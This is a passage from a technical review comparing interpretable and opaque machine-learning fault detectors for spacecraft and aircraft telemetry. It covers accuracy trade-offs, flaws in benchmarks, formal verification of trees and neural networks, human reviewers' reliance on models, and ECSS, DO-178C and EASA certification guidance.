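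Subtle faults are probably the hardest to explain because several measurements can contribute similar amounts. In a severe fault, one measurement might contribute 0.60 and every other less than 0.05, so an error of 0.02 does not change which ranks first. In a subtle fault, the top three might contribute 0.12, 0.11 and 0.10, and the same error can reorder them. Operators can often recognize a severe fault from a plot or a limit alarm, so they need explanations most for subtle faults, where the explanations are least reliable.

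### Hybrids that confine the opaque part

Some designs use an opaque model for only one step and make the rest readable. The nanosatellite study uses a CNN with 665 parameters to detect whether a window contains a fault, and 15 logistic regressions to identify which of 15 signals is responsible. Each regression multiplies a measure of each signal's rapid variation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability, so an engineer can read its weights directly.

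The CNN had a recall of 94.75% and an F1 score of 0.95. The regressions had an average F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.88 for a neural network doing the same job. The researchers chose the regressions because they needed 2 kilobytes of memory, while the network needed 517. The researchers report that the regressions labeled 98% of signals correctly, but if one of the 15 signals is faulty, a model that called them all healthy would get 93% right.

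The regressions are run on the same window separately from the CNN, so their results do not explain the CNN's decision, although an engineer can trace exactly how the regressions produced them. If the CNN raises a false alarm, the regressions may flag a signal that had nothing to do with it, or flag no signal at all. Operators could treat the absence of a flagged signal as a reason to doubt the alarm.

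Other hybrids use the opaque model to predict the telemetry and a readable rule to raise the alarm. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, compared this design with a network that classified windows directly. They used the same type of network for both and tested them on real telemetry from an ESA mission:

| | Precision by event | Recall by event | F0.5 |
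|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and threshold | 99.8% | 72.3% | 92.7% |
| Direct classification | 95.3% | 36.9% | 72.4% |
| Prediction and threshold, reduced to 59 KB of memory | 99.9% | 61.6% | 88.8% |

Here the more readable design was also better at detecting anomalies, although it missed more than a quarter of them. Goetze and colleagues cite earlier research on spacecraft telemetry in which direct classification did better, so the advantage may depend on the data. As with an autoencoder, an operator can compare the expected signal with the actual one, so the threshold decision needs no separate explanation.

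*Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection* (Phillips, 2026) develops the readable part further for the temperatures of Delfi Twin, a small-satellite mission. Each alert lists the affected component, when the deviation began, its size and direction, and the rule that triggered the alert, but not the physical cause. With an accurate temperature predictor, the detector found all 36 simulated events that should have triggered an alert.

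When the predictor was slightly wrong, however, the detector raised persistent false alerts, because one of its rules accumulates small errors over time. Suppose such a rule adds up the part of each error above 0.5 units and raises an alert when the total reaches 5. A constant prediction error of 0.8 adds 0.3 per sample and triggers an alert after 17 samples, even if the spacecraft is healthy. Phillips reduced these alerts by letting the predictor correct itself, but warns that these corrections can also hide a real fault unless engineers limit them.

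The alert in this example would be perfectly faithful to the rule, but operators would still have to find out whether the spacecraft had a fault or the prediction was wrong. Phillips's predictor follows the regular heating and cooling of each orbit, so operators can check it against known physics. If a neural network makes the prediction, they may need a post-hoc method to explain it. *NVExplain* (2026) tested one such method, TimeSHAP, by replacing the past values it ranked as most important and checking whether the forecast changed. TimeSHAP passed 99% of the time on one dataset and 44% on another.

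## How much accuracy an interpretable detector gives up

Adding explanations to a neural network is worth the effort only if the network finds clearly more faults than a model that is already interpretable. It did on Astrone KI, where the network's recall was 96% and the decision tree's was 75% or less. Elsewhere the gap ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole score. The size of the gap depends on how many channels the detector watches, how far back it looks, which features it receives and how many labeled faults it can learn from. Few of the studies tested a tree small enough for a person to read.

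### How large a tree can get

Li, King and Jennions compared four models at Cranfield University in *Intelligent Multi-Fault Diagnosis for a Simplified Aircraft Fuel System* (2025). Their data came from a simulation of a test rig that represents the Boeing 777's fuel system, and the simulation stayed within 3% of the rig's measurements. The pump could leak internally or externally, the heat exchanger could leak or clog, and the nozzle could clog. These five faults could occur in any combination, giving 2⁵ = 32 classes including the healthy one. Each model had to identify the exact combination from one set of readings from 11 sensors.

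The researchers first trained each model at the size that worked best for it, then retrained them all at roughly the size of the logistic regression, which has 384 weights and constants.

| Model | Accuracy at best size | Accuracy at similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 90.1% | 87.9% |
| Support vector machine | 84.0% | 77.3% |
| Decision tree | 83.8% | 71.0% |
| Logistic regression | 79.3% | 78.8% |

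At its best size, the tree was 6.3 percentage points less accurate than the network. With about 3,900 validation cases, that difference is too large to be due to chance. Some of the errors were probably minor, because the labels depend on severity. For example, a heat exchanger with a 45% leak counted as normal and one with a 60% leak as faulty.

But the tree that scored 83.8% had 939 rules and more than 20 layers. One rule that Li and colleagues print has 23 tests. Two of them together require a certain pressure to lie between 0.9944 and 0.9952 bar, a range of 80 pascals. When the researchers added noise to some of the simulated data, they varied atmospheric pressure with a standard deviation of 500 pascals. An engineer could read this rule but would struggle to find a physical reason for it.

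Li and colleagues report that the tree was 82% consistent with engineering insight, meaning that its rules mostly agreed with how pressures and flows should respond to each fault. The logistic regression scored 58%. The four measurements that LIME ranked highest for the network overlapped with the engineers' four by 61%, but this figure comes from a different test and is not directly comparable with the tree's 82%. The tree has 939 rules, and its consistency score does not show that a person could review them.

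The second column of results is closer to what a readable tree would achieve, though the tree tested there still had 400 splits. Limiting model size lowered the tree's accuracy by 12.8 points and the network's by only 2.2. Any single tree for this task needs at least 32 end points, one for each class. Five separate trees, each looking for one fault, might be easier to read, but the researchers deliberately used one model for all the fault combinations.

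### What the features contribute

The fuel-system tree used raw sensor readings, which are poor inputs for a tree. When fuel leaks from the heat exchanger, the flow after the exchanger falls below the flow before it, but both flows also change with pump speed, so neither reading alone is enough to detect the leak. A tree that tests one sensor at a time has to divide the first flow into many narrow ranges and apply a different limit to the second flow in each. If engineers supplied the difference between the flows as a feature, one test could replace many of these.

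The logistic regression could combine the readings itself. For a leaking heat exchanger with a clogged nozzle, it gave the two flows weights of 92.65 and −92.55, which is almost the same as using the difference between the flows. It still missed many heat-exchanger leaks, so the difference alone is not enough. Even so, a tree with better features might do better than 83.8%, and it might also be smaller.

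*Smart Fault Detection in Nanosatellite Electrical Power System* (Rezaee, Nobahari and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to distinguish four simulated faults from normal operation. Adding the average load current to its inputs raised its accuracy from 79.7% to 100%. The paper also reports 98.6% accuracy for a decision tree trained on just two inputs, the load current and the battery's state of charge.

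The 1.4-point gap between these models is an unreliable measure of how much accuracy is lost by choosing the readable one. The tree's 98.6% accuracy matches its 1.4% error on its own training data. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held out of training, its error was 4.3%, so 95.7% is the fairer figure. The network's perfect score also appears to include training data. The average current also seems to be calculated over a whole simulated run. If so, it may have identified the run instead of the fault.

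A fairer comparison gives every model the same features. Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, using real telemetry from OPS-SAT, a small satellite that ESA used for in-orbit experiments until 2024. They summarized each segment of telemetry with 18 features, such as its average, variance and number of peaks, and tested 30 methods at their default settings. The test set had 529 segments, 113 of them anomalous. The error counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

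| Model | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 4 | 8 | 0.946 |
| Boosted trees (XGBOD) | 6 | 12 | 0.918 |
| Random forest | 2 | 22 | 0.883 |
| Logistic regression | 7 | 33 | 0.800 |
| ECOD, a statistical detector | 74 | 74 | 0.345 |

Boosted trees have long been a standard choice for tables of hand-made features like this one. Here they made only six more errors than the network, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison matters little for choosing between a readable and an opaque detector, because a large ensemble of trees is not readable either.

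Logistic regression, with one weight per feature, is the easiest of the strong models to interpret, but it missed four times as many anomalies as the network. Ruszczak and colleagues did not test a decision tree on its own. Some of their features would also be hard to reproduce on board. Two of them, a segment's duration and its number of samples, depend on where people chose to begin and end the segment, and an onboard detector with a fixed window would not have that information.

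### Faults that develop over time

*Machine Learning Approaches for Data-Driven Self-Diagnosis and Fault Detection in Spacecraft Systems* (Crotti and Colagrossi, 2025) compares a readable detector with four support vector machines and five small neural networks. The readable detector is a set of hand-tuned thresholds on each signal's value and moving variance, rather than a tree. Very high variance means an anomaly, and variance near zero means a stuck signal, or lost data if the value is also zero. The other nine models all received 26 features from a 20-second window. The data came from a simulated satellite's gyroscope, Sun sensor, magnetometer and actuators.

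In almost every test, the thresholds classified 93.75% of signals correctly. The learned models scored between 73% and 97%, depending on the model, the sensor and the maneuver. Each of these tests used only about 67 signals, so misclassifying one more signal lowered accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, and small differences mean little. The researchers had tuned the thresholds to faults they injected themselves, which they acknowledge made high scores easy. Still, the learned models had no clear advantage on this task.

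The 6.25% of signals that the thresholds misclassified were all slow drifts away from the true value. A quarter of the signals were anomalous but neither stuck nor lost, and a quarter of those were slow drifts. A slow drift barely changes the variance, so the thresholds missed practically every one. On a spacecraft where drift was the most likely fault, this detector would be nearly useless despite its steady 93.75% accuracy.

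Crotti and Colagrossi then trained a network specifically to detect drifting actuators from the spacecraft's estimated rotation. In a live simulation, it raised an alarm within a few seconds, while the variance threshold raised one only when the drift stopped. An interpretable test could also detect drift by comparing the average of the last ten seconds with that of the ten before. But a healthy signal also moves steadily during a turn, so the test would have to account for the commanded rotation.

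*Fault Tolerance in CubeSat Attitude Determination* (Jeuken, 2026) also found an advantage in using a signal's history. The conventional methods it tested check each sample separately against a manually chosen threshold. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, improved detection accuracy by 10% and found faults more than three times as fast. An isolation forest, an ensemble of trees that flags samples a few random splits can separate from the rest, was no better than the conventional methods and was too large for the memory of typical CubeSat computers. Choosing the isolation forest over the LSTM would not have made the detector more accurate or easier to read.

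### More channels

The gap is largest on the ESA benchmark, introduced in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark contains 14 years of telemetry from 58 monitored channels on one mission and three and a half years from 47 channels on another. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare neural networks with ECOD, the statistical detector that did badly on OPS-SAT.

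ECOD is easy to follow. For each channel, it calculates p, the share of past readings that were at least as extreme in the same direction. It then adds up the channels:

Score = −[ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_n)]

A reading at the middle of a channel's usual range contributes 0.7 to the score, and one that only 1 reading in 10,000 would exceed contributes 9.2. An operator can see at once which channel produced a high score.

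The table gives F0.5 scores, which favor precision. The first ECOD column contains the published scores, and the second is calculated from the published precision and recall. The graph attention network treats channels as connected points and learns how much weight to give each related channel.

| Telemetry | ECOD, published | ECOD, recalculated | CNN | Graph attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
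| Mission 1, 6 channels | 0.448 | 0.469 | 0.408 | 0.055 |
| Mission 1, all channels | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.597 | 0.781 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | 0.219 | 0.484 | 0.712 | 0.547 |
| Mission 2, all channels | 0.062 | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.172 |

On six channels, ECOD did slightly better than the CNN. On all of Mission 1's channels, the graph attention network scored more than eight times as high as ECOD. The recalculation matters most for Mission 2. On all of that mission's channels, ECOD's published score is by far the lowest in its row, but its recalculated score is higher than the graph attention network's.

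Part of ECOD's decline follows from its formula, which adds up a score from each channel. A healthy channel contributes 1.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the channels vary independently, six healthy channels total about 10, with a standard deviation of 2.4. One reading at the 1-in-10,000 level raises that total by 7.5, or three standard deviations. With 58 healthy channels, the total is about 98 and the standard deviation is 7.6, so the same reading raises the total by only one standard deviation and is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

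ECOD also does not use the order of the readings or relationships between channels. It would give a gyroscope frozen at 0.7 degrees per second the same score as a healthy one reading 0.7. The graph attention network can compare related channels over 50 consecutive samples (25 minutes in this study), and it performs better with more samples.

Kotowski and colleagues tested Telemanom, a network that forecasts each signal with an LSTM and flags large errors, and found that its precision was much worse when they trained it on all channels. They explain that each additional channel adds another chance of a false detection. If each channel independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, six channels would produce at least one false alarm on about 6% of days, and 58 channels would do so on about 44%.

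Even with the scores recalculated, the results of Nguyen and colleagues call for some caution. They also tested a graph convolutional network, but its results for all of Mission 1 and for 11 channels of Mission 2 are identical to four decimal places on all five measures. At least one of those rows is almost certainly a copying error. The networks' accuracy figures also don't match the study's own event-based formula, which gives 0.19 for the CNN on six channels, while the table has 0.89. The study may therefore have scored the networks by sample and ECOD by event, which would make even the corrected comparison unreliable. The huge gap on Mission 1 is probably real, but the near tie on six channels may not be.

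### Few labeled faults

ECOD and these networks differ in training data as well as readability. ECOD learns from unlabeled telemetry, while Nguyen and colleagues trained the networks on labeled anomalies. On OPS-SAT, ECOD made 148 errors, logistic regression 40 and the neural network 12. Logistic regression is as readable as ECOD but learns from labels, which suggests that labels explain most of the difference between ECOD and the neural network.

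Labeled anomalies are hard to get. Mission 1 has 118 from 14 years of operation, Mission 2 has 31, and a new spacecraft has none. With so few examples, a flexible model can easily learn details that do not recur, so a simpler model is sometimes more accurate.

Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, describe their entry in a public competition on Mission 1. It came first on the part of the test data that competitors could check their scores against, and third on the hidden part. The entry applies many XGBoost models to each channel, combines their outputs for that channel, and then combines the channels with a final model. They tried logistic regression, an LSTM and XGBoost as the final model, with seven choices of window length. On the hidden data, logistic regression beat the LSTM in six of the seven cases. With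 one pair of window lengths, logistic regression scored 90.0%, the LSTM 59.0% and XGBoost 61.2%.

They trained this last stage on telemetry that the earlier stages had not used, so it could learn from only some of the labeled anomalies. That may explain why the simplest model did best. The system as a whole is not readable, because the logistic regression's inputs are the outputs of many opaque ensembles. But the result is a good reason to try a simple model at each stage before assuming a network will do better.

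### Flaws in the benchmarks

Many older comparisons rely on two NASA datasets, from the Soil Moisture Active Passive satellite and the Curiosity rover, with 105 labeled anomalies between them. Ruszczak and colleagues advise against using them to compare detectors, citing a critique by Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh, among others. Many of the anomalies are trivial, which Wu and Keogh define as detectable with a single line of standard code. Some labels are also wrong, and anomalies are unrealistically common.

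Trivial anomalies can make either kind of detector look better than it is. A complex network can score well on faults that a threshold would have caught, and a simple detector can look as good as the network because the test has no hard cases. Kotowski and colleagues left a third ESA mission out of their benchmark partly because its anomalies were trivial in this sense.

The benchmark still has some of this problem. On a subset of Mission 2, an isolation forest working on windows of telemetry had an F0.5 of 0.949, and on all of that mission's channels the best detector was a rule that flags values more than five standard deviations from the mean. These results are limited evidence that simple detectors can find faults, because 613 of Mission 2's 644 labeled events are rare but planned events, such as resets and maneuvers, and many of them cause sudden jumps. The test data for the full set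 of channels included nine real anomalies, and none of the detectors identified them accurately.

How a project turns a model's output into alarms can matter as much as the model. On six channels of Mission 1, the Telemanom network scored 0.786 with pruning, a step that discards weak detections, and 0.178 without it. The five-standard-deviation rule scored 0.253. A comparison that prunes one detector's alarms but not the other's is therefore weak evidence of which model is better. These 2024 baselines used mostly default settings, and newer detectors have done much better on ESA telemetry.

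The way a dataset is assembled affects its share of anomalies, which can even change how the models rank. In the OPS-SAT data, 20% of segments are anomalous, and the neural network has the best F1. If only one segment in 1,000 were anomalous and each model kept its recall and false-alarm rate, the network's precision would fall from 96% to about 9%, and the random forest's from 98% to about 14%. The random forest would have the higher F1, 0.24 against 0.16, because it raised two false alarms on the normal segments and the network raised four. These counts are too small to establish which model is better.

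### Does a simple model usually exist?

The computer scientists Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, writing with Rudin, offer a general reason to expect a small gap. For most problems, many different models are almost equally accurate. If L(f) is the error of model f and f* is the best model available, the "Rashomon set" contains every model with

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is the loss of accuracy that a project would accept. If this set is large and varied, some of its members are probably simple. A project then only has to find one of them.

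Noise in the outcome makes the set larger. When an outcome depends heavily on chance, as with whether a person will commit another crime, even the best model makes many errors, and a simple one does about as well.

Fault detection fits this condition only partly. In a simulation, the researchers know exactly when they injected each fault, so the labels contain no randomness. The sensors are noisy, but a model can remove some of that noise by averaging over time or comparing sensors, as the CNN on Astrone KI may have done. Noise widens the accuracy gap if a more complex model can filter it out, and narrows the gap if no model can.

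The argument may apply better to telemetry from real missions, because people label it and sometimes disagree about where an anomaly begins or whether there is one. Logistic regression worked well as the last stage of Allegrini and Pompei's detector, which is consistent with this, although that stage's task was much easier than the whole detector's.

One sign of a large Rashomon set is that very different algorithms reach similar scores. But accuracies in the fuel-system study ranged from 79% to 90%, and on OPS-SAT logistic regression made more than three times as many errors as the network. With the features they were given, those simple models were less accurate. Semenova and colleagues could still be right, because they argue that a good simple model exists, not that ordinary training will find it. None of these studies used the newer algorithms that search for the best small tree, and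 Li and colleagues did not train their tree on features such as the difference between two flows.

Airbus's ADAP project came closer to the favorable case because its XGBoost model did about as well as two neural networks. By this argument, a small tree might also have matched them, but Airbus did not include one in its comparison.

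## Whether an interpretable detector is easier to verify and approve

Teams that accept a less accurate detector because people can read it usually hope to save effort later, when they have to show that the software is safe to fly. A small decision tree makes that easier, but partly because its simple structure lets a computer check it without anyone reading the rules. Neither the European space handbook nor aviation regulators require a readable model.

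### Proving that a small tree meets a requirement

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a requirement for every possible input, whereas tests can only sample the inputs. For a small decision tree, a computer can construct the proof by going through every region of inputs that the tree treats alike.

Take the two-test tree for the frozen gyroscope. Let g be the spread of the gyroscope reading over the last 30 samples and a the spread of the accelerometer reading. The tree divides all possible pairs of values into three regions:

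| Region | g (degrees per second) | a (meters per second squared) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 or more | Any value | No fault |
| 2 | Below 0.001 | 0.01 or less | No fault |
| 3 | Below 0.001 | Above 0.01 | Alarm |

Suppose a requirement forbids alarms when a is below 0.005. Only region 3 produces an alarm, and every point in it has a above 0.01, so the tree meets the requirement for all inputs. A second requirement might forbid alarms when g is 0.0008 or more. Region 3 overlaps that range, so the tree violates this requirement at points such as g = 0.0009 and a = 0.02. Engineers would then lower the tree's threshold or reconsider the requirement.

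A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 regions, so a computer can check a requirement of this kind almost instantly. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time needed to prove a single tree robust grows only in proportion to the tree's size. A tree is robust if small changes to an input cannot change its output. A computer could therefore easily verify a tree that is much too large for an engineer to read, such as the 939-rule tree from the fuel-system study.

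The proof covers only the tree. Engineers need hardware data to determine whether a gyroscope that freezes in flight will give a spread below 0.001.

### Larger ensembles

A boosted ensemble adds up one number from each tree, so the verifier has to check combinations of end points. Two trees with three end points each have nine combinations. Some are impossible, for example when one tree's end point requires g below 0.001 and the other's requires g above 0.002. With 300 trees of four layers, there are 16³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁶¹.

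Nearly all of these are impossible too, and how many remain depends mostly on the number of features. The 300 trees contain 4,500 tests. If the tests use two features, with 2,250 thresholds on each, they divide the input space into at most 2,251² cells, or about 5 million, which a computer can check one by one. If they use ten features, with 450 thresholds on each, there can be 451¹⁰ cells, or more than 10²⁶.

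In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom, who works for the aircraft maker Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019) found the same pattern in practice. They suggest that trees may suit safety-critical software better than neural networks when verifiability matters. Their tool, VoTE, finds the possible combinations of end points and checks the output for each. On data with few features, it could handle ensembles of up to 25 trees, each up to 20 levels deep. It was much less able to handle images of handwritten digits, where every pixel is a feature. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) applied the tool to an aircraft collision-avoidance problem.

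A verifier can handle larger ensembles if it doesn't examine every combination. Suppose an ensemble raises an alarm when its total exceeds 0, and the first 100 trees contribute −4 throughout some region. If the other 200 trees can together add at most 3, the total cannot exceed −1, so the verifier can rule out an alarm in that region without examining those 200 trees individually. Chen and colleagues used bounds more elaborately to guarantee the robustness of boosted ensembles with hundreds of deep trees. A verifier that relies on bounds may fail to prove some true properties, but any property it proves does hold.

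Nobody could read those ensembles. A project that wants proofs but doesn't need readable rules could therefore choose a moderately large ensemble, ideally with few features, and lose less accuracy than it would with a single small tree.

### Neural networks

A solver can also prove properties of a neural network. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU is in one of two states, and once every state is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. The proof is difficult because there can be so many combinations of states, up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) for a network with 300 ReLUs.

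Solvers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds first and splitting only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose that a tiny network computes

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

for x between 0 and 2, and that y must never exceed 1.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so a crude bound on y is 2, which proves nothing. The solver then splits the second ReLU into its two states. If x is at most 1, the second term is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is greater than 1, y equals x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1. The requirement holds in both cases, so the solver has proved it.

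Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) made the approach well known with their solver, Reluplex. They applied it to 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, among other properties, that certain networks would never advise that all was clear when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. They also found a counterexample to another property in one network. Some checks took many hours, and a few did not finish. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is efficient in every case, as with explaining large tree ensembles.

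Later solvers are much faster on typical problems. One of them, α,β-CROWN, calculates its bounds on graphics processors and can prove some properties of convolutional networks with millions of weights. For networks that large, the properties are usually local. The solver proves, for example, that no small change to one particular input will alter the output, but that proof does not cover the rest of the input space. But ECSS warns in its machine learning handbook that verification becomes difficult for any nontrivial network and can need more computing power than training did, and it advises projects to back up proofs with sampling.

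A global property is harder to verify for a network than for a tree, as the frozen gyroscope shows. Suppose the detector must raise an alarm whenever one axis of the gyroscope has given exactly the same reading for 30 samples while the accelerometer reading varied. Thirty identical readings have a spread of zero, so for the tree only region 3 has to be checked. The Astrone KI network takes 1,080 numbers as input. Fixing 30 of them to a single unknown value still leaves 1,051 that can vary, and the solver has to cover all their combinations. It would probably find a counterexample, but it might be telemetry that no spacecraft could produce. Engineers would then have to define mathematically which signals are physically possible before the proof would be meaningful.

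A proof also applies only to the version of the network that the solver analyzed. Solvers often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) used this rounding to find inputs that violated supposedly proven guarantees. Spacecraft projects often compress their networks, so they would have to verify the compressed version using the flight processor's arithmetic.

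These proofs are valid even if no one understands the network, because the solver works directly from the weights. Readability helps when a proof fails. An engineer can trace a counterexample to one threshold in the tree, change it and rerun the check. After retraining a network, the engineer has to prove every property again, since all the weights may have changed.

### Whether people catch a transparent model's mistakes

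A proof can show only that a model meets its stated requirements. Human reviewers are supposed to notice missing requirements and rules that make no physical sense, and they need a readable model to do so. Experiments suggest that people may miss a model's mistakes even when they can read it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models differed only in presentation. Some participants saw a linear formula with all its weights, while others saw only the predicted price, and the display listed either two features or eight. The researchers measured how well participants could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they corrected its large mistakes.

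Participants who saw the formula with two features were better at predicting what the model would do, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The model priced a few unusual apartments far too high, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. Participants who could see the formula were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who saw only the price. The researchers suspect that the displayed weights caused information overload and drew attention away from the odd apartment.

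The participants were members of the public estimating one price after another, so the result applies more to an operator looking at a single alarm than to an engineer who spends a week reviewing a tree. It is still evidence against the assumption that a readable model makes errors obvious. An operator who sees that the tree raised an alarm because the gyroscope reading was flat while the accelerometer reading varied may find the logic sound and never ask whether a thruster firing caused the variation.

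Expertise does not solve the problem either. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists who used either SHAP plots or the curves of generalized additive models. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. They sometimes showed the clinicians predictions from a model they had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw a post-hoc explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction.

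| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps for the biased model often highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians. But the heatmaps recovered only about two of the 11 points the clinicians had lost, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were all heatmaps, so the study does not show how the clinicians would have done with an explicit rule such as "age 80 or over", which would have been much easier to reject.

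Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) offer a reason for these mixed results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people check an AI's answer when checking seems worth the effort. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify, but explanations made little difference when the maze was easy.

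This favors a shallow tree, because an operator can check "the gyroscope is flat" against a plot in seconds but cannot check a SHAP weight of 0.50 that way. None of these studies involved spacecraft engineers or fault detectors, though, so a project that relies on human review should test its reviewers. It could plant known errors in a copy of the tree, such as a reversed comparison or a threshold ten times too high, and count how many the reviewers find. If they find four out of ten, the project should not assume they have caught most of the real errors.

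### Requirements and structural coverage

Approval of conventional flight software relies on requirements and tests. In aviation the main guideline is DO-178C, and European spacecraft software follows similar ECSS standards. Under DO-178C, developers break the system's requirements down into software requirements and then into code. They must record links from every requirement to the code that implements it, and from every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. Checking the backward links exposes functions that nobody asked for.

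Developers then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. This measure is called structural coverage, and DO-178C makes it stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| C | Major | Every statement runs at least once |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision also comes out both true and false |
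| A | Catastrophic | Each condition in a decision is also shown to change the outcome by itself |

Level A requires three tests for the decision "gyroscope flat AND turn commanded". Both conditions are true in the first test, and a different one is false in each of the other two, which shows that either condition alone can prevent the alarm. If some code never runs during the tests, a test or requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

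Checking whether requirements-based tests reach every branch works well for a decision tree, because each branch represents a distinct case. A branch that no test reaches is a real finding, and the engineer can ask what fault it is supposed to detect. Tracing the tree's numerical values back to requirements is harder. A requirement may specify that the detector must catch frozen readings, but the training algorithm produced the value 0.001, and an engineer has to justify it afterwards.

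The same coverage measures mean very little for a neural network. Its code consists mostly of loops that multiply inputs by weights and add the results. Those loops run the same way for every input, so a single test can execute nearly every statement and reveal almost nothing about the network's behavior. Tracing requirements to code also fails. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a network has no detailed design linking the two, because its behavior comes from the training process and the weights, and the requirements specify neither.

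That paper also cites a lack of determinism as a problem, which is less convincing, because a trained network with fixed weights is normally as deterministic as a decision tree. The difficulty is that the value of an individual weight can't be traced to a requirement.

One substitute researchers have proposed is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that become active on at least one test input. It was introduced with the tool DeepXplore, and ECSS describes it as a proxy for the quality of the test data. It is a weak proxy because a few inputs might activate all 256 neurons in a layer while testing only a few of the 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that test sets built to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects and contained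 inputs that were less natural.

The tree's advantage can disappear if developers measure coverage carelessly. Software libraries often store a tree as a table of features and thresholds, with a short loop that steps through it. One or two tests would then cover all of the code, as for the network. To keep the advantage, developers have to include the table's branches in the coverage measure or write the tree out as if-then statements.

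### What the European space handbook advises

The ECSS machine learning handbook of November 2024 is the main European guidance for spacecraft projects, but it is not binding. ECSS wrote it for two reasons. Its software standards assume conventional deterministic programs and do not fit learned models, and no European space agency had yet finished a qualification standard for AI, so each project had to define its own.

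The handbook covers software in criticality categories B, C and D. It excludes category A, software that could cause a catastrophe, such as loss of life, with nothing else to prevent it. The handbook would therefore normally cover a fault detector on an uncrewed spacecraft, but it might not cover one for a space station's life-support system.

ECSS advises projects to start with the simplest model that could meet the need, and to consider solutions without machine learning. It says they should move to a more complex model only if the simple one performs too poorly and the gain justifies the loss of interpretability. It lists decision trees among the intrinsically interpretable models. ECSS also recommends favoring explainability "when possible", because this makes errors easier to understand, but accepts that projects can put performance first in applications that gain nothing from explainability.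 It warns that explanations added to an opaque model give only a partial understanding.

This advice is close to the weaker of Rudin's two proposed rules, which would require developers of an opaque model to report how well interpretable models perform. A team that follows the handbook will try a simple model first, record every model it tests, and justify its choice.

The handbook's rule of thumb for performance could disadvantage a readable model. The handbook suggests aiming for an F1 score above 0.9 and discarding models below 0.8, though it adds that the acceptable level depends heavily on the application. The Astrone KI tree, with scores of 0.85 and 0.81, would narrowly avoid being discarded. A fixed cutoff also means little unless the test data contain a realistic share of faults.

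ECSS asks for AI-specific verification of any data-driven model, including a learned tree. This includes checking whether the training data are representative and how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can use the ordinary software standards to review and test if-then rules they wrote themselves. They might be able to do the same with a very small learned tree if they treat it as a proposal, justify each rule and threshold on physical grounds, and write the result into the requirements as conventional monitoring. They could not do this with a neural network. The handbook does not cover this approach, and an approving authority might still ask where the thresholds came from.

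### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation rules do not apply to spacecraft, but the ECSS handbook borrows many of its definitions from them. Aviation authorities have also gone further in turning machine learning guidance into regulation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper centers on "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model. An applicant has to show, among other things, that the model performs as intended throughout its operating conditions.

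That evidence can take a lot of work to produce for any kind of model. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the verification leaves no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the operating conditions into small cells and checking each one. Five parameters with ten intervals each produce 100,000 cells, and 20 parameters produce 10²⁰. A readable tree may need fewer parameters, but the applicant still has to show that its data cover the flight conditions.

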